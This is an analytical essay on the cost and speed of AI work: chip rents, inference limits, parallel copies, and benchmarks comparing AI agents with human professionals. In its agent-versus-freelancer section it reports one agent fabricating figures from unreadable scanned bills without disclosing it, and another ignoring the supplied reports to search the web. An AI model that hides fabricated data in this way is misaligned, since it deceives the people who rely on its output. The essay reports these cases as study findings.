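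Specialised work is a harder case because fewer customers share the cost. The 40-step reinforcement learning run in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* took 763 chip-hours on H200s. That would cost about $3,500 at $4.56 an hour, the September rent reported in a Korean news article, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The supervised training before it took about 17,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $78,000. Together, the two would add $81 per task if a firm performed the task a thousand times, or 8 cents if it performed it a million times. Much of the work in an economy is closer to the thousand-task case, with local rules and unusual equipment that few other employers share.

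### Moving the cost to each use

Reasoning models shift cost from training to running the model, because customers pay for the extra thinking on every task. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work the model will do.

If a developer could halve the 10^26 FLOP of training by having the model think twice as long, each working day would take 2 × 10^18 FLOP instead of 10^18. The developer would save 5 × 10^25 FLOP on training but use an extra 10^18 every working day, so the saving would be gone after 50 million working days. OpenAI could have reached that point in ten days in October 2025. A popular model should therefore get the extra training whenever training can achieve the same result. Longer thinking makes sense for rare, difficult problems and for abilities that no affordable amount of training has yet produced.

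Adding users does not reduce the second term. If the first human-level software needs 30 million tokens for an hour of expert work, the hundredfold increase imagined earlier, each hour will cost a hundred times today's typical figure, however many customers there are. Developers can sometimes move this cost back into training by training a smaller model on a slow model's answers, which spreads the cost of a year's worth of the slow model's thinking over all the smaller model's users. Until they do, amortisation will do little to lower the cost of the systems that Drexler's claim is about.

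### Affordable to own

In 2017, Drexler's figure of $150,000 bought a machine with a peak of 0.96 PFLOP/s, which one H100 now slightly exceeds. If the price of computing had fallen by a factor of 1.35 per year, Epoch AI's long-run rate, the same capacity would cost about $10,000 in 2026. That estimate looks too low because of the current shortage: renting one H100 for a year at $2.74 an hour costs $24,000. Even at that price, a firm could rent the chip continuously for more than six years before spending $150,000.

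Computing capacity alone doesn't make the chip useful. A single H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, far too little for Kimi K2.6, the open model discussed earlier, which needs about three of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. At the reported September rent of $6.75 an hour each, the three would cost about $20 an hour, or $177,000 a year. Running a leading open model on a dedicated machine therefore costs more each year than Drexler's laboratory would have paid in a single one-time payment.

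That machine would have about seven times the capacity of his at the same numerical precision (more at the lower precision that inference often uses), and it could serve many users at once. A firm with enough work to fill it would get good value, while one with a single task at a time would be paying for hardware that mostly sat idle. Even then, $20 an hour is less than most skilled employees cost. Smaller models avoid this problem, and if the lag of less than a year that Epoch AI found continues, anyone willing to wait can own hardware that runs a model as capable as last year's best.

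### Affordable to rent

Most customers pay by the token rather than renting a whole chip. Epoch AI compared this cost with wages. A software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging. GPT-5, at $10 per million output tokens, would do the same task for $1 to $10. On tasks it could do, the model was 5 to 100 times cheaper than the engineer.

An employer would usually save less, because someone has to check the result. Ten minutes of the engineer's time costs $8 to $17, more than the tokens. Failed attempts also cost money, and they may take longer to check than successful ones.

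The token price seems to include a large contribution to research. If a 1 PFLOP/s machine produces 330 tokens per second, as estimated earlier, it produces about 1.2 million an hour, and at a rent of $2.74 an hour they cost $2.30 per million. That is less than a quarter of what OpenAI charged. The difference has to cover development, staff, idle capacity and any profit. But the estimate is rough, and varying the model's size and the utilisation within the earlier ranges gives anything from 25 cents to $9 per million tokens.

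Token prices for a given level of ability have fallen very quickly, but the rent for the chips that AI systems run on has risen in 2026. The one-year lease price of an H100 rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour and the hourly rent of a B200 from $2.63 to $5.10, according to 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from June. By September, a B200 rented for $6.75 an hour. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four NVIDIA chip models by 17% to 21% from October, according to Scott (2026), *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

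Even the price of the H100, which came out in 2022, rose by 22% in the month to early September. Firms that couldn't get newer chips went back to it, although chips normally lose value as better ones appear. Its price has been erratic since. By mid-October, EconoTimes put actual transactions at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate at $3.53.

AI work is still inexpensive compared with human work. A working day of AI work priced at $7.60 would cost about $9.80 at the advertised rate. But for the price of a given AI ability to keep falling, software has had to improve faster than chip rents rose.

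### Affordable at scale

The price that one new customer pays for an AI system may not be available to a million new customers. In June, cloud companies had no on-demand chips left to rent, and a buyer who wanted 1,000 chips faced a wait of 12 to 15 months, according to 中财网. A small firm could still buy tokens at the posted price, but a firm that wanted to replace ten thousand employees at once would have had to find the hardware first.

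A few companies hold or use much of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI's later medians for the leading developers are:

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
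| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% |

Together they used a little under two-fifths of the total. The figures are very uncertain, particularly Google DeepMind's, which could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, while Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's supply. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, up to $15 billion a year for one of its data centres and part of another.

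Developers sign contracts for compute years ahead to secure supply. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports commitments of up to $567 billion from the company's filing, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion. The larger sum is about twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $16.8 billion. However, Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave whenever they like.

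Under these contracts, a company must pay for chips for years whether or not it uses them. Hardware therefore becomes a fixed cost in the formula, like training, instead of a running cost that a developer in principle pays only when someone uses the model. Only a large volume of work can spread that fixed cost. If demand fell short, the cost per task would rise even though each task still took the same number of FLOP.

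The larger obstacle at the moment is too much demand for the available hardware. By the earlier estimate, 1 PFLOP/s of hardware running a model like GPT-5 does the work of 1 to 12 people on tasks the model can handle. Sixteen million H100s would then do the work of 16 to 190 million people at once, or about three times as many workers if they ran around the clock. If suitable software arrived tomorrow, running all of them around the clock would cover the work of about 1% to 12% of the world's roughly 5 billion working-age people, and only if the hardware were used for nothing else.

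Scarcity on that scale would raise the price. An H100 rents for less than $3 an hour partly because today's software can't do most of an engineer's job. If one chip could reliably do work worth $50 to $100 an hour, employers would have good reason to bid far more than $3 for it. Until suppliers could make enough chips to meet demand, low production costs wouldn't bring the price down, and chip owners would collect much of the saving.

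If the stock of AI chips kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, within three to five years it could run enough digital workers to match the whole working-age population. More efficient software would shorten that time. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last unless the economy is transformed, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Human-level software might bring about that change. During those first years, almost any firm might be able to afford a single digital worker, but few could afford a large staff of them.

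## How fast a single copy can run

Premise 5 is that an owner can use spare capacity to speed up one copy of a system, not only to run more copies. This can fail, as a small model on one chip shows. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters, so it needs 16 billion FLOP per token. An H100 with a peak of 1 PFLOP/s could do the arithmetic for 62,500 tokens per second, but a single user gets at most about 206. The chip could serve another 300 people at the same speed, but it can't use that spare capacity to generate the first user's text any faster.

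### One token at a time

To write a token, a language model passes numbers calculated from the text so far through each of its layers in turn and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software must pick a token and add it to the text before the model can start on the next one.

Each pass needs the model's active parameters. The arithmetic units on a chip sit beside a little very fast memory, which is too small for most models, so the chip has to fetch the parameters from its main memory again for every token. This sets a ceiling:

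tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its main memory. An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes per second, and Llama 3 8B takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the chip can read the whole model about 206 times per second. This limits output to about 206 tokens per second, because generating each token requires a full read. The limit doesn't apply to the user's input, because the chip can process thousands of input tokens for each read.

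A larger example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. At one byte per parameter, the chips have to read 49 gigabytes for each token. NVIDIA's B200 can read 8 terabytes per second, which would allow 163 tokens per second. But it has only 192 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least nine B200s.

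The ceiling on speed depends on how the operator divides the model among the chips. If each chip holds a few complete layers, a token passes through the chips in turn, only one chip reads at a time, and the ceiling stays at 163 tokens per second. If each chip holds a slice of every layer, they can all read at once. Sixteen B200s would then have a combined bandwidth of 128 terabytes per second and a ceiling of about 2,600 tokens per second. The model's reported speed is 78.1 tokens per second. Most gaps of this kind arise because operators serve many users together and chips that share a model lose time exchanging results.

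### Sharing each read

Operators let many users share each read of the parameters, which is called batching. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculated how many users can share a read before arithmetic becomes the limit. Reading and arithmetic take equally long when

number of users = (bytes per parameter × FLOP/s) ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

For an H100 at two bytes per parameter, that is about 300.

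Operators have to choose between speed and output because a model like DeepSeek's activates different parameters for different tokens. The estimate that up to 300 users could share a chip without slowing one another down assumes that they all need the same parameters. One user's token needs 49 gigabytes of parameters, but the tokens of a hundred users together need nearly all 1,600 gigabytes. Erdil estimates the amount by assuming that each token activates parts of the model at random. The table applies a simplified version of that estimate to the sixteen B200s, counting only the time they spend reading parameters.

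| Users served together | Gigabytes read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 430 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 1,530 | 84 | 8,400 |
| 1,000 | 1,600 | 80 | 80,000 |

An operator who reserved the machine for one user would give up about 97% of the output they could sell. Going from one user to ten cuts each user's speed almost ninefold and barely raises total output. Going from 100 to 1,000 barely slows each user, so an operator with enough customers has little reason to stop before 1,000.

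Long texts add memory reads that batching can't share among users. To write each token, the model has to reread the intermediate results it has stored for all the earlier ones, and each user has a separate store. Erdil calculates the effect for Mistral Large 2, which has 244 gigabytes of parameters. At 100,000 tokens of text, the store takes up 36 gigabytes per user, so with more than about seven users the chips spend longer reading the stores than the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its store to about 6 gigabytes for the same length of text, but this requires more arithmetic. The extra reading matters for agents, which often work with long histories.

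### Splitting a model across chips

Sixteen chips can read sixteen times as fast as one, but a thousand chips are not faster still, because chips that hold slices of the same layer have to combine their results before any of them can continue. A typical layer needs four such exchanges in sequence, so a model with 80 layers needs 320 per token. Each exchange takes longer as more chips are added.

In its simplest form, Erdil's estimate for *N* chips is

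time per token = exchanges × 2 µs × (√*N* − 1) + bytes read ÷ (*N* × bandwidth)

where a µs is a millionth of a second. The second term shrinks as chips are added and the first one grows. For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and takes up 140 gigabytes, the formula gives these speeds on H100s:

| Chips | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|
| 2 | 45 |
| 8 | 155 |
| 26 | 235 |
| 100 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 50 |

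Increasing the hardware thirteenfold, from 2 chips to 26, makes one copy about five times faster. Adding more chips after that makes it slower, though with a thousand chips the real decline would be gentler because an engineer would connect them differently. The formula also overestimates the speed of small groups of chips, since it leaves out a fixed delay of about 6.8 µs at the start of each exchange. At 320 exchanges per token, those delays alone would keep the speed below 460 tokens per second, even if reading and arithmetic took no time.

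Newer chips speed up a single copy less than their FLOP/s suggest. NVIDIA's H100 has about eight times the peak arithmetic speed of the V100, which is two generations older. In Erdil's more detailed calculation, switching from the V100 to the H100 raises the top speed of Llama 3 70B from 105 tokens per second to 152, an increase of about 45%. This comparison is close to a direct test of premise 5.

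Larger models are also slower to run. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed. The rule applies to models that use all their parameters on every token, and it agrees well with Google's measurements of its PaLM models. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, took 4 milliseconds per token at best, and the largest, with 540 billion, took 32.

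### Getting more from each pass

Speculative decoding partly avoids the wait for the previous token. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model calculates the probability it would have given each one. The software accepts the draft up to the first token that fails a random test based on the two models' probabilities, replaces that token with one drawn from a corrected distribution, and starts a new draft. The resulting text has exactly the same probability distribution as text written by the large model alone.

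If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, and the small model drafts *k* tokens at a time, the average number gained per pass is

(1 − *a*^*k*) ÷ (1 − *a*)

Erdil measured acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. At 0.8, a five-token draft yields 3.4 tokens on average. If the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, drafting adds half the time of a large-model pass, and generation is about 2.2 times faster overall. Longer drafts soon stop helping because the small model eventually predicts a wrong token. At that acceptance rate, even an infinitely long draft that took no time would yield an average of only five tokens per pass.

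Diffusion language models generate many tokens at once instead of one at a time. They start with a block of blanks or random tokens and revise the whole block over several passes. A model that needs 16 passes to finish 64 tokens averages four tokens per pass. But tokens chosen at the same time can clash, as when one half of a sentence assumes a singular subject and the other half a plural one. More passes fix such errors but reduce the gain in speed.

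Developers can also design an ordinary model to run faster. In Erdil's formula, time per token rises in proportion to the number of layers but more slowly with their width, so a wide, shallow model runs faster than a narrow, deep one of the same size. Running two parts of each layer at the same time can cut the exchanges from four to two. These designs may not be as capable, and a developer who gives up ability for speed hasn't shown that premise 5 holds for the original model.

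### Faster memory

Some companies build chips with much faster memory. Groq's chips read memory at up to 80 terabytes per second, about 24 times the H100's rate. But Erdil found that Groq's service was generally only two to three times as fast as the fastest service using NVIDIA chips. This fits his estimate that doubling memory bandwidth alone cuts the time per token by 20% or less.

Cerebras goes much further by making each processor out of an entire silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into dozens of chips. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) explains that each wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory beside its arithmetic units. The parameters stay there while tokens move from wafer to wafer through successive layers. AI 2027 lists the memory bandwidth as 21,000 terabytes per second, more than 6,000 times the H100's. A wafer can also hold whole layers of a large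 model, so most exchanges happen inside it rather than across a network.

In May 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras running Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens per second. According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026), this was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud service, which used ordinary AI chips, and 23 times as fast as the median. The next-fastest service therefore ran at about 146 tokens per second, and the median was about 43.

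At 21,000 terabytes per second, this system could read all 500 gigabytes of Kimi's parameters in 24 µs, which would allow more than 40,000 tokens per second. Memory is therefore no longer the bottleneck, and the remaining delays come from arithmetic, moving data within and between wafers, and the large number of steps in each pass.

The machine also isn't affordable in Drexler's sense. Kimi's parameters fill at least 12 wafers, and AI 2027 puts the cost of owning each wafer at $2 million to $3 million, so 12 would cost $24 million to $36 million. The owner can spread that cost across many users, because while one wafer processes one user's token, the others can process other users' tokens. A small firm can therefore rent time on the machine, though it can't reasonably buy one.

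An even more specialised chip could have a model's parameters built into its circuits, so it wouldn't need to fetch them from memory. But it could run only that model, which is a serious drawback when developers replace their best models every few months.

### What speed costs in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 75 tokens per second and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 66 on standard service in September 2026. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a faster, paid service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second. That maximum is ten times the speed Artificial Analysis measured, though OpenAI describes it as up to 14 times its standard speed.

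OpenAI's *Flagship models* shows how the price of using the same model rises with speed. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $20 in batch mode, which is for jobs that can wait, $40 at standard speed and $80 in fast mode. Ultrafast mode costs $120 until the end of February 2027. After that it will cost $240, twelve times the batch price.

A moderate speed-up has become much cheaper. Willison (2026), in *Claude*, reported that Anthropic's fast mode, introduced in February, charged six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the current model's product page, lists the same speed-up at twice the normal price. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Fast mode*, the service runs the same model in a faster configuration. It generates text faster but does little to shorten the wait before the first token.

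Very high speed is still scarce. OpenAI offered Ultrafast only to select customers at first and said it would widen access as capacity grew. By December, OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* listed it for two newer models and for Codex, the company's coding agent, on eligible plans.

Faster writing speeds up a whole task by less than the token rate suggests, because some of the time goes on other things, such as running software tools. Cerebras tested GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks such as reports and financial models, and found that Ultrafast completed the tasks 5.6 times faster than standard service. If the writing ran 14 times faster, then about 12% of the original time went on other things, and even instant writing would have made these tasks less than nine times faster. Cerebras sells the hardware, so it has an incentive to choose favorable tasks.

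### Faster than whom?

GPT-5.6 Sol, at 75 tokens per second, runs about nine times as fast as Epoch AI's figure for human thought. That is far below the speedup implied by a popular argument that compares only clock rates. A processor runs through about 2 billion cycles per second, while a neuron can fire at most about a thousand times, which would make machines think two million times faster. If neurons typically fire once a second or less, as Carlsmith estimates, the ratio is two billion or more.

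Comparing a chip's clock rate with a neuron's firing rate is a poor way to predict how fast an AI system will work relative to a person, because a clock cycle and a neuron's firing involve different amounts of work. A 2-gigahertz chip that delivers about 75 tokens per second to a user goes through about 27 million cycles per token, many of them used for other users' arithmetic or for waiting for data. A neuron can combine signals from thousands of synapses each time it fires, and billions of neurons work at once. High clock rates do suggest that hardware could go much faster than it does now, but they don't predict the speed of any system on sale.

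Human thinking speed is also uncertain. AI 2027 equates 500 words per second with 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that people think at 10 words per second, or 600 per minute. Epoch AI uses 380 per minute, which would make 500 words per second 79 times human speed. Neither figure measures how much a person gets done with each word of thought, so the last column below uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for each second of skilled human work on METR's tasks.

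| Speed of one copy | Multiple of human speed, AI 2027's baseline | Epoch AI's baseline | By work done on METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 tokens per second (standard) | 5.6 | 8.9 | 0.3 to 2.7 |
| 188 (2.5 times standard) | 14 | 22 | 0.7 to 6.7 |
| 750 (Ultrafast) | 56 | 89 | 2.7 to 27 |

Ultrafast already produces more words per second than AI 2027 predicted for the end of 2027, although the model running at that speed is far from the superintelligent one in the forecast. A single copy at standard speed may complete work no faster than a skilled person. The last column assumes that newer models need as many tokens as GPT-5 did and write them all in sequence, and either assumption could be wrong.

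Premise 5 therefore holds, but within limits that have little to do with spare FLOP/s. On today's machines, a hundredfold surplus of computing power can't make a copy run a hundred times faster. An owner can make a copy several times faster by running it on more chips and having fewer other copies share them, and perhaps ten times faster by using special hardware.

### Copies or speed

AI 2027 calculates how a very large operator might choose between running more copies of a model and running each copy faster. It assumes a model with 10 trillion parameters running on 1,000 specialised chips of a kind that a leading company might have in 2027, each with 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 17.8 terabytes of memory. At one extreme, each chip serves 440 users or agents at once, which gives 440,000 copies, each generating 45 tokens per second. At the other, each group of ten chips serves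 ten copies, which gives 1,000 copies, each generating 1,350 tokens per second.

The second arrangement makes each copy 30 times faster but allows 440 times fewer copies, so total output falls by about 93%. The forecast falls between the two arrangements, with an average of 300,000 copies running at about 20 times human speed over 2027. Its headline figure for the end of the year is a million copies at 50 times human speed, but its detailed table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second for the final quarter. That is about 32 times human speed, based on the forecast's human baseline of 10 words per second.

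The fast end of the range is doubtful. AI 2027 assumes that communication between the ten chips would not slow them down, and considers this assumption unlikely to change the results much, but Erdil finds that communication is the main limit on speed. The imagined model has 250 layers, so even with only two exchanges per layer, it would need 500 exchanges per token. At 1,350 tokens per second, each exchange would have to take less than 1.5 µs, but the fixed delay on NVIDIA's current hardware is 6.8 µs. Speculative decoding could close part of that gap, and chips designed for the purpose could close more, as the Cerebras results suggest. Without such improvements, the operator could run many copies at moderate speed but could not run a few very fast ones instead.

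### Which work splits into parts

If a task divides cleanly, a customer can get it done sooner by splitting it among many copies, even if none of them is fast. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. A lead agent gives each subagent, which may be a copy of itself or another model, part of the job.

Many copies can split the work of checking 10,000 contracts for a risky clause almost perfectly, because each contract can be checked on its own. The same is true of searching a large program for a known type of error. Running many copies can also help with hard problems whose answers are easy to check. If one attempt in a hundred finds a proof, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a proof checker can pick it out. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, though, so their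 attempts are not fully independent.

Other work has to happen in order. An engineer tracing an intermittent fault chooses each test based on the last result, so a thousand engineers can't run the tenth test before somebody has seen the result of the ninth. The same is true of a long derivation, where each line builds on the one before, and a negotiation, where each offer depends on the last.

Most large jobs are a mixture. If a fraction *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and *n* copies share the rest, the job speeds up by a factor of

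1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to predict the gain from extra processors, and the same law applies to extra copies of an AI system. When a tenth of the work is sequential, ten copies make the job 5.3 times faster and a thousand copies make it only 9.9 times faster. A single copy running ten times faster would do slightly better than the thousand, because it would also shorten the sequential part.

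Coordination is partly sequential. If a lead agent writes 200 tokens of instructions to each of 1,000 subagents, the 200,000 tokens take 44 minutes at 75 tokens per second. If it instead briefs 30 deputies and each deputy briefs about 33 others, the instructions take less than three minutes. But deputies who can't see one another's work may make choices that don't fit together. In a software project, hundreds of copies can write separate components at the same time once the lead agent has decided how the components will exchange data. If that decision is wrong, many of them have to start again.

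## Measured times and costs on the same tasks

Token speeds and Amdahl's law show how fast an AI system might finish a job. Researchers can measure its actual speed only by giving people and AI systems the same tasks and timing both.

### Agents against freelancers

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared people and AI agents on 16 computer tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records or building a company's landing page. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task and recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse clicks. Four agents attempted the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source system OpenHands, one running GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4.

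On the tasks that both the agents and the freelancers completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4.

But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower, and some of their failures were hard to spot. One agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another struggled to extract figures from the company reports it had received, and searched the web for reports instead. The cost figures don't include the time someone would need to catch these failures.

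The agents were fast partly because they wrote programs for almost everything, including slides and logos, while people mostly clicked and dragged. People also did things that nobody had asked for. Two of the three freelancers who built the landing page made it work on phones and tablets, while every agent built a page for laptops only. So some of the extra time people spent made the product better.

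The freelancers were allowed to use AI, and did so in about a quarter of their 48 recorded sessions. Those who gave it one step at a time worked 24.3% faster than people without AI. Those who had it do the whole task were 17.7% slower, because they spent so long checking and debugging. This slowdown comes from about three people, since three-quarters of the roughly 12 sessions with AI were of the first kind. Wang and colleagues point out that these people may also have been less skilled at the work to begin with.

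### Professional work in 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used a much larger sample. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the professional and a model.

The professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task, which cost $361 in wages. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and cost about 76 cents, so it was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper. The experts preferred its work to the professional's 39% of the time.

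OpenAI's better models took longer, so their raw speed advantage over the professionals was smaller. GPT-4o was 327 times faster, but experts preferred its work only 12.5% of the time.

The 90-fold figure is a rough estimate. Patwardhan and colleagues measured the model's time directly, but the professionals reported their own times, which other experts reviewed. The paper also gives another average for the professionals' time on the same 220 tasks, 9.5 hours instead of 6.7, which would make GPT-5 about 127 times faster.

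The tasks also leave out much of a working day, including conversations with colleagues, proprietary software and unwritten knowledge. The instructions contain everything the worker needs. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Models did best on tasks that took people less than two hours, and their results got steadily worse as the tasks got longer.

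### When the time limit decides the winner

GDPval compares one finished product with another. Much research work has no natural end point, because a program can always run a little faster or a model score a little higher, so whether a person or an AI system is quicker depends on how good the result needs to be.

METR's RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, compares AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. When both had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours each, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents reached a decent result sooner but then got stuck, while the experts kept improving.

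Those models were from 2024. By November 2026, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

One way around the problem is to fix the quality and measure the time it takes to reach it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) did this in a pilot experiment with people working with AI. Each participant had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

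This comparison covered only one task, and it was between two models rather than between work with and without AI. The hours also counted only active human work, so the wall-clock times could have been longer. Still, the 1.8-fold difference is much smaller than GDPval's 90-fold, and it is closer to what an employer would notice.

### Why a time horizon is not a speed

METR's time horizon, the best-known figure that ties AI work to human hours, measures how hard a task a model can do. People often misread it as the model's speed or as the length of time it can work without help.

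METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. For each task, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, METR averages the times of the skilled people who succeed. An agent then attempts the task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has this form, where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer:

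probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *H*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *H*, the probability is one half. The agent's own running time doesn't appear in the formula. Moving a model to hardware that ran it ten times faster wouldn't change its time horizon, provided it already finished within METR's limits.

METR reports that agents are typically "several times faster" than people on tasks the agents complete, partly because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and look up fewer things. METR doesn't report exact times, because these depend heavily on which company runs the model and how the agent is set up.

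GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can take over all two-hour tasks, or that it has an even chance of succeeding at each one.

One of the main developers of the time-horizon measure writes in a note for METR (2026) that some work is only worth automating if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Horizons also vary widely by field. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

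METR counts work as a single long task only if it doesn't split up easily. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are not a 1,000-hour task by this definition, because a thousand copies of a model could do one each. A long time horizon is therefore evidence that a model can complete a long chain of dependent steps.

### What the horizons were in November 2026

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, which is about 3.3-fold growth per year. By November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold per year.

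Models did worse where success was hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at hard-to-check work too. METR rated the best recent test designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

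Training probably explains much of the difference. In coding and mathematics, a program can check an answer immediately, so developers can use reinforcement learning on huge numbers of attempts. Researchers may not know for months, if ever, whether a new research direction was a good choice.

The human times used to calculate the horizons are also uncertain. METR's standard analysis treats the average time for each task as exactly known, even if only a few people attempted it, and ignores those who failed. For some tasks nobody succeeded, so METR had to estimate the time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference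 between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

The uncertainty is worst for the longest tasks, which matter most now. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, Cotra (2026) says that the human times for these tasks are more often guesses. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

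Some errors go in the other direction. METR thinks its human times probably overstate how long experts would take, because the people it hires start each task without prior context. A task that takes a newcomer 27 hours could take an engineer who already knows the code much less time.

Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to be careful with the older part of the trend, but it doesn't weaken the recent part, because outside that range the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to a straight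 line.

Another criticism is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with those that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI has also said that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. People disagree about how to interpret the gap, but some of it surely comes from missing context, because most requests from colleagues lack the complete instructions that come with a METR task.

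### Two enormous proofs

The two clearest cases of many copies of an AI system finishing a large job quickly come from mathematics. In both, the job was to rewrite an existing human proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude wrote the proof in 11 days with limited human guidance, and that Anthropic describes it as work expected to take years. One researcher directed dozens of agents.

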